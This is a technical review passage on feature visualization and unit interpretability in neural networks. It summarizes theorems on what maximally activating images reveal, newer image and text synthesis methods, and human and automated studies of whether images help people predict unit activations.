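In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone who can modify a network can make its feature visualizations unrelated to how its units behave on natural images. They didn't expect this to happen often, so they also tested an unmodified network.

They reasoned that if a visualization explains how a network processes natural images, it should activate similar units to those images in the earlier layers. They tested this on units in the last layer of InceptionV1, because each corresponds to a known class, such as cats. They compared earlier-layer activations for three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph of a class with the visualization for that class. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when the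 same units are among the most active for both images.

They rescaled the results so that pairs of photographs from the same class scored 1 and pairs from different classes scored 0. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0. In many of these layers, a synthetic cat was about as similar to a real cat as a photograph of a flower or a pizza was. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

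Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The score might fall below 1 just because photographs of a class share backgrounds and lighting that a visualization should leave out if it isolates the cause. That doesn't easily explain scores near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects. However, the test used the 2017 recipe on last-layer units of one network, so it provides little evidence about visualizations of units in the middle layers, or about MACO.

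### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualization is guaranteed to help people predict a unit's activation. They treat the unit as a function f that maps each input, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualization, which shows the inputs with the highest and lowest activations and the values of those activations. The user can then apply any rule D to predict f(x) for another input x.

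One simple rule is to predict the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations every time. Its error is never more than half the range. The theorem states that for several broad classes of functions, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any function f in such a class and any rule D, the class contains another function f′ with exactly the same visualization for which

max_x |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

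where f′_max and f′_min are the highest and lowest activations of f′. In other words, the visualization allows for a function on which the rule does no better than the midpoint guess at its worst input.

The result covers functions in general, neural networks, neural networks trained to minimize their error on a dataset, functions made of straight pieces, and monotonic functions, which never switch between rising and falling. A simple case shows why knowing that a function is monotonic doesn't help. Suppose the input is one number, and the activation is 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1. The activation could stay near 0 until just before input 1, or it could rise close to 1 just after input 0, so at input 0.5 it could be almost anything from 0 to 1.

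A second theorem covers an easier task, in which the user only has to say whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. No rule can guarantee success for any of the classes above, or for convex functions, which curve upward.

If the user knows that the function is a straight line and the input is a single number, the two endpoints determine every activation between them. For example, if the activation is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, it must be 0.5 at 0.5. With two input numbers, the lowest and highest activations are no longer enough. Suppose f(x, y) = ax + (1 − a)y, with a between 0 and 1. The lowest activation is 0 at (0, 0) and the highest is 1 at (1, 1), whatever a is. The activation at (1, 0) is a, so it could be 0.1 or 0.9. Knowing how steep the function can be also helps a little, because a low enough limit lets the user tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum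 or the minimum.

These results concern guarantees and don't show that trained units usually behave like the worst function in their class. A user who has several images and knows something about similar units may predict much better than the midpoint rule. Experiments are needed to measure how well people do in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining it with other methods.

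### Sampling a range of images

Activation maximization looks for a single best image, which may be unlike most images that activate the feature. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet nearly every sequence contains around 600 heads. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and shows that the image maximizing s(x) − λR(x), the activation score minus a weighted regularizer, is the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The regularizer therefore acts as an assumption, usually a crude one, about which images are likely.

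They propose describing a feature by a whole distribution of images. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they look for the one closest to natural images. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β·s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, q(x) is its probability in the new distribution, and β controls the strength of the preference for high activations. With β at 0.5, raising an activation from 6 to 10 increases an image's weight by a factor of about 7. Weakly activating images become less likely, but there is no sharp cutoff like the one that separates the top 20 examples from the rest.

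The team draws images from this distribution with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise over many steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, predicts the finished picture, computes the gradient of the feature's activation with respect to that prediction, and nudges the image in that direction.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 randomly chosen, strongly activating features from DINOv3, a recent image model. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt that makes an image generator activate the feature. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations, which averaged 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer. Four people and two AI models then viewed four images per feature from each method, without being told which method had made them. The raters described what the images shared and scored how clear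 the shared concept was from 1 to 4.

| Method | Human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS. These results measure how clear the images look, but nobody used the descriptions to predict the feature's activation on new images. The raters didn't score real top-activating photographs, so the study doesn't show whether EnergyDPS images are easier to interpret than those.

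EnergyDPS relies on a learned image prior, so the old objection to such priors applies to it too. The diffusion model will tend to turn a heart-shaped pattern into a plausible photograph of something heart-shaped. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that affect the model being studied. EnergyDPS is also slower than ordinary optimization.

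A second 2026 method, from *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualizes features inside diffusion models themselves. It follows the gradient in the model's compressed representation of an image at one chosen step of generation. It starts from a picture the model generated with the feature amplified, rather than from random noise. This helps the search, but some of the final image may come from that starting picture.

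### Writing text that activates a feature

Text is harder to optimize than images because a program can't change a word slightly, the way it can brighten a pixel. It has to replace whole tokens. A common approach uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would raise the activation, tries a sample of them, and keeps the best. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found this estimate unreliable. The replacements that helped were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, although the largest improvements tended to rank high.

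The search also gets stuck easily. Cardoso and colleagues ran it repeatedly from the same starting text, and the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the feature's highest dataset activation. Their method, ADAPT, first builds several short texts from tokens the model assigns high probability. It then improves them in separate groups, so that one early success doesn't replace the others. On 486 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than the basic gradient method on 70 percent of features, and higher than two other methods on 79 and 84 percent.

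Just as synthetic images can be noisy, text from the basic method looks like gibberish, mixing languages, punctuation and fragments of words. An earlier method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), therefore penalizes text to which a language model assigns low probability. To test whether such a penalty helps people, Cardoso and colleagues had three raters score texts for 60 features on how clearly each text showed its feature's pattern. Adding a penalty to the basic method made no significant difference to the scores, and gibberish that activated a feature more strongly than the dataset's best example was nearly always interpretable. ADAPT's texts scored highest.

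This suggests that regularization matters less for text than for images, perhaps because people can still recognize a meaningful word among nonsense. But the raters also saw the feature's top dataset examples and the research team's explanation, so they were judging whether a text matched a known pattern, which is easier than discovering the pattern from the text alone.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) put more weight on fluent text. They had a second language model periodically rewrite EPO's texts, either by proposing new versions or by filling in the words around the most strongly activating tokens. They tested 205 SAE features and counted only texts whose fluency was in a range typical of human writing. Standard EPO and both variants produced texts that activated the feature more strongly than the strongest corpus example for about 95 percent of the features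 where they could compare the two.

Some of these texts corrected a misleading impression. Judging by its top corpus examples, one feature seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but texts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature fired mostly on the number "1", contrary to its description on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o, which was given the description and the top examples, wrote texts that missed this. The optimized texts activated the feature strongly because the search followed the model's activations, not the label. Graham and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often synthesis corrects a label.

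All of these methods run a new search for every feature. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to write the text directly, in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. It is a modified copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model. It receives a direction v in the original model's activation space and writes a passage x. Its reward during training is

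s(v, x) = max_t cos(v, h_t(x))

where h_t(x) is the original model's activation at token t, and the cosine is 1 when that activation points exactly along v. Anyone can check a passage by running it through the original model.

The method did well on directions that the team had built from known concepts. The team gave a language model eight passages for each of 334 directions and asked it to choose the right concept from ten. It chose correctly for 96 percent of the directions with the generated passages and 61 percent with the best passages from a corpus of 10 million tokens, so the generated passages evidently conveyed the concepts more clearly.

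Results for SAE features were more mixed. The writer produced eight passages for each of 512 features it hadn't seen in training. For 89 percent of the features, at least one passage activated the feature, and for about 30 percent, the best passage activated it more strongly than the strongest corpus example. A language model then wrote descriptions of the features from these passages. The descriptions fitted only 38 percent of new corpus passages that activated the features, compared with 71 percent for descriptions written from corpus examples. The descriptions from synthetic passages were better at rejecting passages that didn't activate the feature, so they were accurate about a narrow part of what it responded to.

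De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the low recall to a lack of variety. The reward favours the single best passage, and the eight passages for a feature amounted to about 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 from the corpus. Choosing the most varied passages from a larger batch didn't close the gap. The writer also failed on 29 percent of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1 percent of features for topics, so the features it can illustrate are not a representative sample of the model's features.

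## The first experiments on predicting a unit's response from images

Researchers published feature visualizations for more than ten years before anyone tested whether the images help people predict what a unit inside a network does. Earlier experiments on explanations had asked people about a model's final output. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than Feature Visualizations*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first test on intermediate units. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are a kind of image network that includes InceptionV1.) They wanted to measure how useful synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe are, and as a simple baseline they included photographs that strongly activate the same units. To their surprise, people predicted more accurately from the photographs.

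### One trial

Each trial concerns one unit. The left of the screen shows nine reference images with very low activations, and the right shows nine with very high activations. Two query photographs appear in the centre, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant chooses the one that activates the unit strongly.

Each query image comes with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which stand for "not confident", "somewhat confident" and "very confident". Participants choose an image and rate their confidence with a single click on one of its numbers. They have no time limit. After each answer, the program puts a green frame around the correct image so they can learn from their mistakes.

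One unit in an early layer, for example, seemed to distinguish horizontal stripes from vertical ones. A participant could compare the two groups of reference images, notice the difference in direction, and look for stripes in the query images. This requires no knowledge of neural networks. The researchers told lay participants that the strongly activating images were the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query image would be another. On the study's project page, the question is simply which of the central images is more similar to the ones on the right.

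This is a forced-choice version of forward simulation, so random guessing is correct 50 percent of the time. Participants only have to choose an image, so they can answer correctly without being able to say what the unit responds to.

### The two experiments

The team took units from a version of InceptionV1 trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each unit was a channel, and its activation on an image was the average over all positions in the image. They measured this before the step that replaces negative values with zero, so an image could push the activation well below zero. The lowest-activating images therefore show what suppresses the unit. An SAE feature has no equivalent images, because its activation can't be negative.

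The photographs came from a set of 50,000. In trials with nine reference images on each side, the low query image was one of the 20 photographs with the lowest activations, and the high query image ranked between 91st and 110th from the top. The team had meant to use 200 photographs at each end, but a programming error reduced this to 110. For the synthetic reference images, they ran the 2017 recipe both to raise and to lower the activation, and added a diversity term.

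| | Experiment I | Experiment II |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 experts | 10 experts and 13 lay people |
| Units | 36 random and 9 hand-picked | 80 random |
| Reference images | Natural, synthetic or none | Natural or synthetic |
| Format | Nine high and nine low | One or nine high, with or without low |
| Main trials per participant | 135 | 160 |

The experts were familiar with CNNs, and most also knew about feature visualization. Every participant saw every type of reference image, in an order that varied between participants. When a unit reappeared with a different type of reference image in Experiment I, its query images were new, so participants could not answer by remembering a particular photograph. To check attention, the researchers added trials in which one query image was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of 180 such trials in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in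 Experiment II.

### Accuracy, speed and confidence

In Experiment I, participants chose correctly on 92 ± 2 percent of trials with natural reference images and 82 ± 4 percent with synthetic ones (margins are two standard errors). Without reference images, they were close to chance, so nearly all of the improvement over guessing evidently came from the reference images.

Guessing makes both scores look better than they are. Suppose participants recognize the answer on a share k of trials and guess on the rest. Their accuracy is then

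k + (1 − k)/2

so 92 percent accuracy means that they recognized the answer on 84 percent of trials, and 82 percent accuracy means 64 percent. Real participants also have hunches, which makes this a rough conversion, but it suggests a gap of about 20 points between the two kinds of image instead of 10.

Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images on the trials they got right, and they were much more likely to say they were very confident. Natural images were more helpful in most layers of the network, including those whose units respond to simple patterns and those whose units respond to parts of objects.

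When Experiment II repeated the comparison with nine images on each side, accuracy was 91 percent with natural images and 72 percent with synthetic ones. The natural score had barely changed from the first experiment, but the synthetic score had fallen 10 points from 82 percent. Experiment II used mostly different units, none of them picked for being easy to interpret. Accuracy with synthetic images seems to depend more on the choice of units, so 82 percent isn't a reliable estimate of how well the method works in general.

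Later studies also found an advantage for natural images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reproduced it with online crowd workers on some of the same units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine models and found that the advantage wasn't specific to InceptionV1.

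### More images, and images from the other end

Some publications show one feature visualization per unit, others show several, and a few add images that minimize the activation. To find out how much this choice matters, Experiment II compared four formats: one or nine high-activating images, either alone or with the same number of low-activating ones.

With only one high-activating image, accuracy was 73 percent for photographs and 64 percent for synthetic images. The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 65 percent, but the difference is small compared with the margin of 5 points. Photographs did better in all four formats. Adding more images or including low-activating ones tended to help, especially with photographs, which gained 18 points between the smallest format and the largest, while synthetic images gained 8. A single photograph was about as useful as 18 synthetic images.

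Extra photographs may help more than extra synthetic images because each photograph contains many things unrelated to the unit. A viewer who sees a dog on a lawn can't tell whether the dog or the grass matters, but a second photograph, of a dog indoors, suggests that it's the dog. Extra synthetic images are less likely to help if they mostly repeat one pattern.

Borowski and colleagues expected synthetic images to be easier to use in early layers than in later ones, but the results didn't show this. They suspect that the diversity term and settings not tuned to each layer spoiled some of the synthetic images for early layers. For the unit that seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes, the direction was surprisingly clear in the photographs, while the lines in the synthetic images appeared to run at random.

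Low-activating images help by letting people rule out an answer. After Experiment I, a few participants said that comparing the two sides had been a crucial clue. If one query image clearly belonged with the low-activating images on the left, the other had to be correct. These comments led the team to vary the format in Experiment II.

Among the easiest units were some that seemed to separate recognizable things, such as food and cats. If the low-activating images for such a unit all show food, a participant can reject a query image of food without working out what the high-activating images have in common. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later confirmed that people can beat chance by elimination. A high score in the full format may therefore overstate how well people know what activates a unit, and how well they would do with a catalogue of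 only top-activating examples, where they can't use this strategy.

### Experts and hand-picked units

The researchers expected experts to do better than lay people, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). Both groups did much better with natural images than with synthetic ones. Among the experts in Experiment I, computational neuroscientists did about as well as machine learning researchers, even though many of the neuroscientists probably knew similar images from work on animal brains.

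With only 23 people, Experiment II could have been too small to detect a modest benefit of expertise. Still, it makes sense that experts had little advantage, because the task mostly requires people to compare pictures. Knowing how InceptionV1 works doesn't help someone decide whether a frog looks more like the images on the right. The result meant that researchers could recruit lay people online for later studies instead of experts.

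Experiment I also addressed an old worry that papers on feature visualization might show only the units with the clearest images. Most of the nine hand-picked units came from a gallery in the appendix of *Feature Visualization*. The team chose the units for two layers themselves because the gallery had no suitable ones. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units than on the random ones. The difference wasn't significant for natural images (p = 0.59) or synthetic images (p = 0.18) alone, but it was significant for both combined (p = 0.035). The researchers conclude that hand-picking has a small effect at most.

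That conclusion applies to this task. With natural images, participants were right so often on all units that they had little room to do better on the hand-picked ones. The experiment didn't test how easily people can describe a typical unit, so a gallery could still mislead people about that.

### Correct answers that nobody could explain

At the start of both experiments, participants used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of photographs that strongly activated the same unit. The researchers chose three of the hand-picked units for these ratings, to give the method a good chance. The average rating was still close to neutral, and individual ratings varied widely. When participants in Experiment II rated the same units again at the end, the average had risen significantly for only one of the three.

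In interviews afterwards, participants described some synthetic images as intuitive and others as matching no concept they could understand. A few found the images exhausting. Four said their first gut feeling about the images was more reliable than further thought. Participants had used many cues, including colours, edges, repeated patterns, line orientation and small objects, and most had changed their strategy during the experiment. Lay participants in particular said the feedback after each trial had helped them learn.

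Synthetic images can therefore help people predict a unit's response even when many of them don't find the images intuitive. People can underestimate or overestimate how much an explanation helps them.

The researchers also wrote that, looking back through the trials, they were often surprised that participants had found the correct image, and that "the reasons for this are unclear to us". In one trial, the high query image was a frog. The synthetic images on the left seemed to contain eyes and limbs, while those on the right seemed to contain eyes and earthy colours, so the frog could have belonged to either side. For this unit, eight of the ten participants still answered correctly with synthetic images and nine with natural ones, though each of them saw different photographs.

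The experiment didn't measure whether participants could have labelled the units, which matters for anyone using the results to judge labels. A participant could correctly choose the frog because it somehow looked right, but be unable to say what the unit responds to.

Natural images weren't better for every unit. On one unit, four of ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images and nine did with natural ones. On another, the numbers were reversed. Borowski and colleagues think the less helpful images in each case were too varied for people to find what they had in common. Ten answers are too few to say much about any one unit, but looking at both kinds of image gives some protection against a bad set of either.

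### Whether the test favours natural images

Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that photographs may have done better because the query images were photographs too. Photographs that strongly activate a unit may just look more like other photographs that do, and a participant with synthetic reference images must also relate an unfamiliar pattern to an ordinary scene. The researchers reply that feature visualizations are meant to explain how units respond to natural images, which is also what people care about in real applications.

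The reply is convincing if the aim is to predict responses to photographs, but it doesn't show whether participants learned what causes the activation. For example, if the strongest photographs for the InceptionV1 unit that seemed to respond to dog fur mostly show dogs, the high query image will usually show a dog too. A participant who wrongly believes the unit detects dogs' heads will choose the dog and be correct.

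The reference and query photographs came from the same collection, so properties that occur together in one group usually occur together in the other. Participants could therefore do well without knowing which property causes the activation, which makes the result weak evidence against the claim that synthetic images isolate causes. Comments from reviewers and audiences led the team to test that claim more directly. In the resulting 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph. Borowski's dissertation, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), includes both studies and concludes that experiments need to match the claims they test.

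The synthetic images also typically activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. They showed what drives a unit far beyond its usual range, but the questions were about activations within that range. The researchers tried stopping the optimization once an image activated the unit about as strongly as a photograph. These images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so they didn't provide a fairer comparison.

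### Extreme query images

The researchers wanted to estimate the most that these images can help, so they chose query images from opposite extremes of a unit's range to get the best performance they could. A participant with a perfect score can tell a photograph near the very top of that range from one at the very bottom. Participants never had to make predictions about the more than 99 percent of the 50,000 photographs that lie between these extremes.

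A test like this would miss the problem with the imaginary contracts feature, whose top 20 snippets all came from contracts. If the reference snippets and the high query snippets came from those 20, and the low query snippets had nothing to do with contracts, participants could score 100 percent by learning to pick the contract every time, despite the label's low recall and precision.

The scores of 92 and 82 percent are therefore better suited to comparing two kinds of reference image than to measuring how well people understand InceptionV1's units. The comparison also covers only the 2017 feature visualization method, which MACO has since improved on. Borowski and colleagues wrote that they would next use query images with more similar activations.

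## Other models, learned features and less extreme images

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the image task on nine vision models and made the query images less extreme. They mainly wanted to know whether larger models, or models trained on more data, have units that are easier to understand. They had two reasons to expect this. Models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same properties of images. Larger models also have more units, so each one might need to respond to fewer unrelated things.

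### Nine models with similar scores

The smallest model was InceptionV1, which the study calls GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters. The largest was ConvNeXt-B, a 2022 design with 89 million. Some of the others differed in only one respect. For example, one ResNet-50 network was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, another was trained first on 400 million images from the web, and a third was trained to resist adversarial examples.

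Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did the task with nine high-activating and nine low-activating reference images. For each model, the team chose 84 units at random and collected answers from 30 people per unit. Across all versions of the experiment, more than 1,900 people completed 133,310 trials on 767 units. The team kept 76,000 responses and rejected the rest, mostly because workers had failed attention checks, rushed or taken far too long.

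Participants were right about 80 percent of the time when the reference images were photographs, whatever the model's size or training data. No model clearly beat InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse. Most differences between models weren't statistically significant. The team designed the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so the results are good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but the study could have missed a small one.

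The models' accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, also had no relation to how well people predicted their units' responses from photographs. In 2026, Colin and colleagues found no link between capability and interpretability in six newer models either.

Photographs helped more than synthetic images for all seven models the team compared them on. The team left out the two vision transformers because the standard recipe produced incoherent images for them. Synthetic images were considerably more useful for the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary one, as earlier work had suggested, but photographs still helped much more. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that synthetic images may help less because most of the network's layers process them so differently from photographs.

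Some units within a model were considerably easier to interpret than others, and the team looked for properties that predicted which. A unit's depth in the network was a good predictor only for the two models trained on 400 million images, where later layers were easier. Units that responded to one small area of an image, or to few images at all, were not reliably easier, though the team had expected them to be. An SAE feature therefore isn't necessarily easy to interpret just because it is rarely active.

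### Less extreme query images

The 80 percent figure comes from query images at the far ends of each unit's range. For each unit, the team ranked the ImageNet training photographs by activation, used the top 180 as possible reference images and took the high query images from the next 20. They did the same at the low end.

They then made the task harder by moving the query images toward the middle of the range while leaving the reference images at the extremes. The table shows roughly where the high query image would rank among a million photographs.

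| Version | Source of the high query image | Approximate rank in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the reference images | 200th |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 10,000th |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 50,000th |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 150,000th |

The team ran the harder versions on the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained on 400 million images. Accuracy with photographs was about 83 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50 in the easy version. It dropped sharply for both models in the medium version, and lower percentiles made the task even harder. The team tried synthetic reference images only on the ordinary ResNet-50, and accuracy with them fell close to chance in the medium version.

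The step from easy to medium, which Zimmermann and colleagues describe as a small change, is large in terms of rank, from about 200th to about 10,000th. But a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 percent of all photographs, so most people who read a label such as "stripes" would expect it to apply to that photograph. The drop in accuracy suggests that they would often be wrong, or wouldn't be able to see why the label applied.

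Even the very hard version is easier than most real uses of a label, because participants can compare two images and know that one activates the unit much more than the other. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about the original task, which used two carefully selected images instead of random ones.

### Whether the harder images are a fair test

Zimmermann and colleagues considered the objection that the harder versions might be unfair to participants. A unit's strongest activations might all be caused by cats, for example, while its moderate activations are caused by something else. Reference images of cats would then be irrelevant to a query image from the moderate range.

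If this were common, the distribution of activations should have a small second peak at the high end. The team plotted the distributions and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. They concluded that the easy and hard query images probably reflect the same kind of behaviour.

This is evidence against a large, clearly separate group of strong activations, but several causes can still produce a smooth distribution. For example, two equally large groups whose activations follow bell curves with the same spread form a single peak if their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. A very small group would also be hard to see. The 180 photographs that supply the reference images are less than 0.02 percent of the dataset, so their activations could have a separate cause without producing a visible bump.

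The objection makes little practical difference to someone labeling a unit, because the top examples are a poor guide to moderate activations either way. If moderate activations have a different cause, the top examples don't show it, and if they have the same cause in a weaker or less obvious form, people in the experiment often failed to recognize it.

The study's measure of activation may also contribute to the difficulty. For units in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, the study averages activation over all positions in the image. A photograph could therefore reach the 95th percentile because a small part of it matches the pattern exactly, or because a large part matches it roughly. After seeing nine photographs full of the pattern, people could easily miss either kind of match.

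### Why easy units didn't stay easy

Nearly all units became harder to predict as the query images became less extreme. The size of the drop had no strong relationship with a unit's score on the easy task, which used the most extreme images. If some units were just clearer than others, the units with the best easy scores should have dropped least. Researchers therefore can't use the easy task to find units whose labels will still work at lower activations.

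Chance accounts for some of this. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80 percent, a score based on 30 answers will typically be off by about 7 points. The difference between an easy score and a hard score will typically be off by about 11 points. Some of the units that seemed easiest probably scored high by chance.

Another likely reason is that the easy task can't distinguish between units that behave very differently below the extremes. For example, two units might each have striped fabric in all 200 of their strongest photographs. The first responds to any stripes, so its photographs at the 95th percentile show fences and zebra crossings. The second responds strongly to striped fabric but also weakly to faces, text and leaves, which are much more common and make up most of its photographs at the 95th percentile. Participants would do equally well on both units in the easy version. In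 the hard version, they could still look for stripes with the first unit, but the second unit's photographs would have no clear pattern to look for.

### Single neurons and learned directions

If the second kind of unit is common, people might do better with directions that separate the different things that activate a neuron. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Local vs Distributed Representations* with 80 ResNet-50 neurons, based on the sample from the nine-model study.

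For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most strongly. They then used a method called CRAFT to find ten directions that could approximately reproduce the activations of the neuron's whole layer on those photographs:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₀d₁₀

Here, a is the list of the layer's activations on one photograph, d₁ to d₁₀ are the directions, and z₁ to z₁₀ are the amounts of each. None of these numbers can be negative, which tends to make many of them zero. An SAE also describes activations as a sum of directions, but it learns one large set from a whole dataset. For each neuron, the team kept whichever of its ten directions was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.

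Participants then did the forced-choice task with either neurons or directions. The reference images were nine of the 150 most strongly activating photographs and nine of the 20 weakest. The team recruited 560 people online and analysed 15,720 responses from the 393 who passed the checks.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Accuracy with neurons | Accuracy with directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: standard task | 138 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
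| II: low-activating images from similar categories | 133 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: photographs combined with synthetic images | 122 | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Directions did better in all three experiments, although the evidence was weakest in the first (p = 0.04). The advantage was larger in deeper layers.

The team designed Experiment II to stop people from succeeding by elimination. In one trial from Experiment I, the low-activating images made it obvious that the neuron didn't respond to monkeys, which was enough to find the answer even though it was hard to say what the neuron did respond to. For Experiment II, the team chose low-activating images with the same ImageNet labels as the high-activating ones, or with labels from the same broader category if there weren't enough exact matches. Accuracy with neurons fell drastically in the deepest layers, but across all layers the advantage of directions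 over neurons wasn't significantly larger than in Experiment I. The team thinks its control was only partly successful and leaves a better one to later research.

The model also seemed to rely more on the directions than on neurons. When the team set a feature's activation to zero on the 300 photographs that activated it most strongly, the model's output score fell further for directions, except in the earliest group of layers.

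This supports studying directions, but the comparison favours them because the team kept only the most common pattern among each neuron's top photographs. That removed the rarer patterns that make a polysemantic neuron confusing, so people found one part of a neuron's behaviour easier to recognize than the whole. Nobody tested the other nine directions, which people would also need to understand to explain the neuron. The images again came from the extremes, so it is also unclear whether people would do better with directions than with neurons at the 95th percentile.

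Colin and colleagues cautiously describe the task's score as a measure of visual coherence, meaning how much a feature's top images look alike. People who can group images correctly may not know why the images belong together.

### Replacing the participant with image similarity

If people succeed by noticing that images look alike, a program that measures similarity should do the task too. Zimmermann and colleagues released their human responses as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), to help researchers develop such a program. The dataset includes each participant's choice, confidence and response time, and the images they saw. Testing whole models with people is too expensive. The team estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

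In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues tried LPIPS, an existing measure of image similarity. It agreed with the human data for early layers of ResNet-50 but was less accurate for later ones.

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a newer measure called DreamSim, which its developers had trained to match people's judgements of similarity. For each trial, the program calculates s(q, E), the average similarity between a query image q and a set of reference images E. It then estimates the probability of choosing correctly:

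p = σ( α · [ (s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)) ] )

The plus signs mark high-activating images and the minus signs mark low-activating ones. Suppose the high query image has an average similarity of 0.6 to the high reference images and 0.3 to the low ones, a difference of 0.3. If the low query image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, its difference is −0.1. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives a margin of 0.4, so the high query image is the better match for the high reference images. The function σ turns this margin into a probability, which is 0.5 when the margin is zero and approaches 1 as the margin grows.

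The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises. The team set it using human scores for 5 percent of the units and didn't fit anything else to the human data. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials.

This score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.98 for whole models and 0.80 for individual units. The team estimated that even a perfect method would reach only about 0.82 for individual units, because each unit's human score came from only about 30 answers. LPIPS reached about 0.5 on individual units.

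The team also tested the score on units in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 that people hadn't seen before, selecting the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in each model. The high group had an average machine score of 0.99 in both models, while the low group averaged 0.63 in InceptionV1 and 0.59 in ResNet-50. As predicted, 236 new participants did best on the high group and worst on the low group, with accuracies close to the machine scores.

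The program predicts almost all the variation in human scores that isn't due to chance, and it does this by comparing pictures, without identifying what a unit responds to. This strongly supports treating the task as a measure of visual coherence. It may also explain why Borowski and colleagues saw people choose correctly in trials where nobody could say what the unit was responding to.

### Seventy million units

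Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models without human participants. They estimate that the same comparison with people would have cost over a billion dollars.

The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. Much of the early research on feature visualization used InceptionV1, so published examples from it may give a favourable impression of vision models in general. The best units scored similarly in every model. The models differed mainly in their worst units, and some had a large group that scored barely above 0.5.

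Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The nine-model study hadn't found this for photographs, but nine models are too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably. Scores in the larger sample also followed a clearer pattern across layers, starting high, dipping in the first fifth of the network, rising through most of the rest and falling again near the end. Units in wider layers, which have more units to divide features among, tended to score higher.

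The team then followed one ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass and then declined, while the model's accuracy kept improving. They suspect that networks first learn simple features such as colours and basic shapes, which people recognize easily, and later replace them with more complex ones.

The network scored above chance before any training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A unit with random weights can respond most strongly to mostly blue photographs, which people can easily match. As with the random directions in BERT, a clear pattern among a feature's top examples doesn't show that the model has learned to use that pattern.

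These comparisons used query images from the extremes, so a high machine score has the same limitation as a high human score in the easy task. Zimmermann and colleagues also mention the risk that developers might optimize models for the score and produce ones that score well but are still hard to understand.

### SAE features in vision models

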